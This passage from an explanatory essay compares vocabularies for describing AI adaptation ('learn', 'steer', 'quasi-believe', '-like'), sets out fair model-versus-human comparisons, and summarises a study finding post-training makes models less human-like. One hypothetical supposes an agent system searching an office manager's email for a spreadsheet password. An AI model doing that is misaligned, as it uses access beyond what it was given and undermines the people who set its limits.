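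Chalmers uses the prefix "quasi" to set aside whether the belief is real, but a reader could easily think he has decided that it isn't.

Congdon suggests replacing "believe" and "desire" with "predict" and "steer", words borrowed from a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. "Steer" works well for agent systems. It doesn't imply feelings, since guided missiles also steer, but it does lead people to expect the system to correct its course when something gets in the way.

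Another proposal is to add "-like" and say that a model shows "goal-like behaviour" rather than that it has a goal. The argument is that a system that acts as if it had a goal can do the same damage whether or not it has one, so safety researchers can report the behaviour without claiming that the model has a goal.

It is hard to know when to drop the suffix "-like", because people disagree about what the plain word requires. Keeping the suffix until someone has shown that the system has the required capacity doesn't settle that disagreement. In the spreadsheet case, "learning-like" fits if learning requires a lasting change, but if learning requires only doing better after feedback, the system learned and the suffix is wrong. Writers still have to say which sense of "learn" they mean, and once they have, the suffix adds nothing.

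### One sentence in eight versions

None of these writers discusses the colleague's sentence, so the versions below apply their advice to it.

| Vocabulary | Version | What a reader can predict | What it leaves out | What it may wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The model learned from its mistake and changed its approach | After a failure, it will try something else | The error message and how long the change lasts | It will avoid the mistake next month |
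| Shanahan | The agent system ran its program, found out that some amounts were text and wrote another | What its tools return will affect what it does | Whether it will keep what it found out | It checks everything it says in this way |
| Bender and Inie | The office manager used a software manipulator. Its first output caused an error. With the error message as further input, its next output met the success condition | Different input can give different output | How the second program dealt with the fault | The second output may have worked by luck |
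| Shardlow and Przybyła | The system generated a second program from a context that included the error message | Without the message, the second program might have been different | Whether the second program worked | The message may have had no effect |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | The automaton failed to complete the task, then performed it differently and reached the end state | It can do tasks of this kind | What caused the change | It was following a fixed routine |
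| Dennett | The system wanted the total, believed the pound signs were in the way and removed them | It will look for ways round other obstacles | The mechanism and how long the change lasts | It cares about the total and is as consistent as a person |
| Chalmers | The system quasi-wanted the total, quasi-believed the pound signs were in the way and removed them | The same as with Dennett's version | The same | Somebody has shown that its beliefs aren't real |
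| "-like" | The system showed learning-like behaviour after an error | Its behaviour may change after an error | What it did | Whatever happened wasn't learning |

Dennett's version is the most useful for predicting what the system will do when something new goes wrong. Suppose next month's spreadsheet is locked with a password. Someone who thinks of the system as wanting the total might expect it to search the office manager's email for the password, and might restrict its access to that email in advance. A reader of the Bender and Inie version would get no such warning, though that version does make clear that a person chose to use the system.

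The versions also treat "mistake" differently. A bookkeeper who makes a mistake can apologise, and her employer can hold her to account. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton says he thinks language models are responsive to norms, which includes adjusting after a correction, but don't own them, which would mean treating their claims as commitments they can be held to. "Mistake" is therefore fine if it means falling short of a standard, but misleading if it suggests that the software will answer for the result.

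A writer can use any of these vocabularies without saying how long the change will last, which is what the office manager most needs to know. A better sentence would be "After an error message, the agent system rewrote its program to remove the pound signs, but it saved no note, so it may make the same error next month." Nearly all its words are ordinary. It is better because it identifies the system, the cause of the change, and what may happen later.

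### What a fair comparison has to include

"Language models learn faster than people" could be true or false, depending on details it leaves out. A fair comparison specifies the unit, the sense of adaptation, the time period, and what the unit is being compared with.

The unit being described matters because an agent system can keep a correction until next week, but a bare model can't. The unit matters in biology too. A single bacterium usually can't adjust to an antibiotic that kills its kind, but a population can become resistant within days because the few that happen to survive multiply. So "bacteria adapt to antibiotics" is true of the population, over many generations.

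Even within one conversation, how adaptive a model looks compared with a person can depend on the period measured. Grammatical priming soon fades in people, but the words stay in a model's context, so a model could look more adaptive than a person after an hour and less adaptive after a month.

A badly chosen baseline can make the same fact look impressive or trivial. Barandiaran and Almendros calculate that GPT-3 needs about 350 trillion arithmetic steps to summarise a short essay. A person doing these steps on paper, at ten seconds each and 40 hours a week, would need about 500 million years, which makes the model seem far beyond human ability. But they add in a footnote that a human brain unconsciously does the equivalent in about a second or less, and compared with that the model seems quite ordinary.

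The baseline for comparing a person with a model also includes the preparation each has had. Both might pick up reversed labels from two examples, but Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3's training text equaled 4,000 lifetimes of reading, and the person inherited a brain shaped by evolution. "From two examples" therefore describes only the last stage of the learning in both cases.

ARC Prize's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with the median human tester is close to fair. It concerns task acquisition within a single game and gives a measure (the number of actions) and a human baseline, but it should also name the harness.

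### Four systems and four senses

The table compares a model in one chat, an agent system that saves notes, a healthy adult and a single bacterium.

| System | Context sensitivity | Task acquisition | Lasting learning | Self-maintaining adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in one chat | Yes | Contested: small networks learn new tasks close to their training, but people disagree about how far large models go beyond theirs | No: the change ends with the chat | No |
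| Agent system with memory | Yes | Contested: some have solved unfamiliar games, but outsiders can't inspect their training data | Contested: it can save a correction and use it later, but people disagree about whether the file is part of the system | No for ordinary systems; contested for one that had to earn money for its own server |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | No clear case in a single cell | Contested: biologists disagree about whether single cells learn | Yes |

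The cells are contested for different reasons. More evidence could settle whether a large model has acquired a new task, especially if researchers controlled its training data. But people can agree on what a file contains and does and still disagree about whether it is part of an agent system, because they draw the system's boundary in different places. Evidence can't settle that disagreement, but a writer can avoid it by saying "the system with its notes".

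The table also shows why "more adaptive" means little by itself. The bacterium maintains itself and the model doesn't, but the model can follow instructions in a language it has just read about, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale. A person has all four kinds of adaptation, which may be why people use one word for all of them and expect a system that has one kind to have the rest.

### Conditions that people would also fail

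Comparisons often hold models to standards that nobody applies to people. Barandiaran and Almendros list complex planning and multi-step reasoning among the models' reported weaknesses, but remark that few people are good at these either. They also describe *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-publicised 2025 study by Apple researchers, which reported that reasoning models failed at hard problems. Later analyses attributed much of the failure to faults in the test and to limits on how many tokens the models could write.

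The Tower of Hanoi illustrates the effect of such a limit. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, which is 7 moves for three discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Somebody who understood the method perfectly would still fail a test that required writing all 32,767 moves on one sheet of paper. A better test of whether a system knows the method would be to ask it, and people too, for a program that prints the moves.

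Definitions can be unfair in the same way. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker means something only if she intends her listener to respond in a certain way, to recognise that intention, and to respond partly because he recognises it. Some critics conclude that language models can't really use language, because they have no such intentions. Leighton points out that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie doesn't have them either, and that adults don't need them to say "How's it going?" He objects to making the most sophisticated human cases the requirement for language as a whole, though he doesn't think Grice was wrong about deliberate assertion or deception.

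Identical conditions aren't always fair, however. A model may have seen an exam's questions in training, and it can reread every word of a conversation while a person has to rely on memory. The conditions should depend on what the test is meant to measure. A test of what people and models can do at work might allow both to use search engines and notes. A test of memory should forbid notes for the person and keep the earlier text out of the model's context.

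### A matching score is not a matching process

Two systems can give the same answer for different reasons, as Shanahan's Bob and BOT did. People tend to forget this when a score for agreement has a name like "human-likeness".

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent measurement of this kind in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments from 208,021 participants, with almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants saw compound words and pressed one of two keys to indicate whether each word existed in English. One participant correctly accepted "bloodshed" and rejected "bunkpunk", but wrongly rejected "seaplane".

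The researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to what the participant did, using the log loss that developers also use in training. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.2 to the participant's rejection of "seaplane" and another gives it 0.02. Their losses are 1.61 and 3.91, so the first model counts as more human-like because it gave the error a higher probability. A model that gives nearly all its probability to the right answer scores poorly whenever a person gets it wrong.

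In nearly every direct comparison, models predicted people less well after post-training than before. The table gives the average difference as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the values.

| Comparison with the model before post-training | Average loss of human-likeness (d) |
|---|---|
| Models trained to follow instructions | 0.11 |
| Models trained to reason | 0.14 |
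| Models trained to handle images | 0.07 |
| Instruction-trained Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction-trained Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Instruction-trained Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction-trained Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are consistent but very small, since psychologists usually call even a d of 0.2 small. The difference has grown in newer versions of Qwen, a family of open models, even though the versions without post-training have become better at predicting people. It is largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that pre-training captures common human biases in reasoning and that training models to give correct answers then overwrites them.

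After post-training, the models' single most likely answer matched people's answers less often than before. Overconfidence alone would not cause that drop, so it can't be the whole explanation.

These results don't show that a model thinks less like a person after post-training, or that it thought like a person beforehand. A system can predict what people do without thinking as they do, as when a supermarket uses its records to predict that a customer will buy ice cream in July. A person might also score low if they tried to guess how thousands of strangers would answer these questions.

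Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model that had been trained further on some of these experiments. It predicted people better than its starting model did, even on new tasks, by an average d of 0.28. So further training can raise the score as well as lower it, depending on what developers train for. Researchers would need other evidence to show that Centaur reaches its predictions the way people reach their decisions. They could examine the computation inside it, for example, or look for cases where two proposed processes lead to different choices. Accurate predictions are not enough, since two quite different circuits both came close to ideal predictions in the small networks trained on Markov chains.

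The researchers told models a participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any available diagnosis and questionnaire results. This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that participant's behaviour, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, even in experiments where age is known to affect behaviour. A model may therefore change its style when given a description of someone without getting better at predicting what that person will do. However, the participant's earlier responses in the transcript may already have contained most of the useful information in the description.

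Human-likeness can also be measured in writing style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares human text with text that models write from the same opening words, before and after post-training. It measures how far each continuation matches a large collection of human text word for word, and argues that post-training moves models away from such text. This measure would rate plagiarized text as more human-like than a novelist's original prose. A model could do well on this test and badly on the psychology experiments, or the reverse, so anyone who calls one model "more human-like" than another should specify whether they mean its choices, its style or the process behind them.
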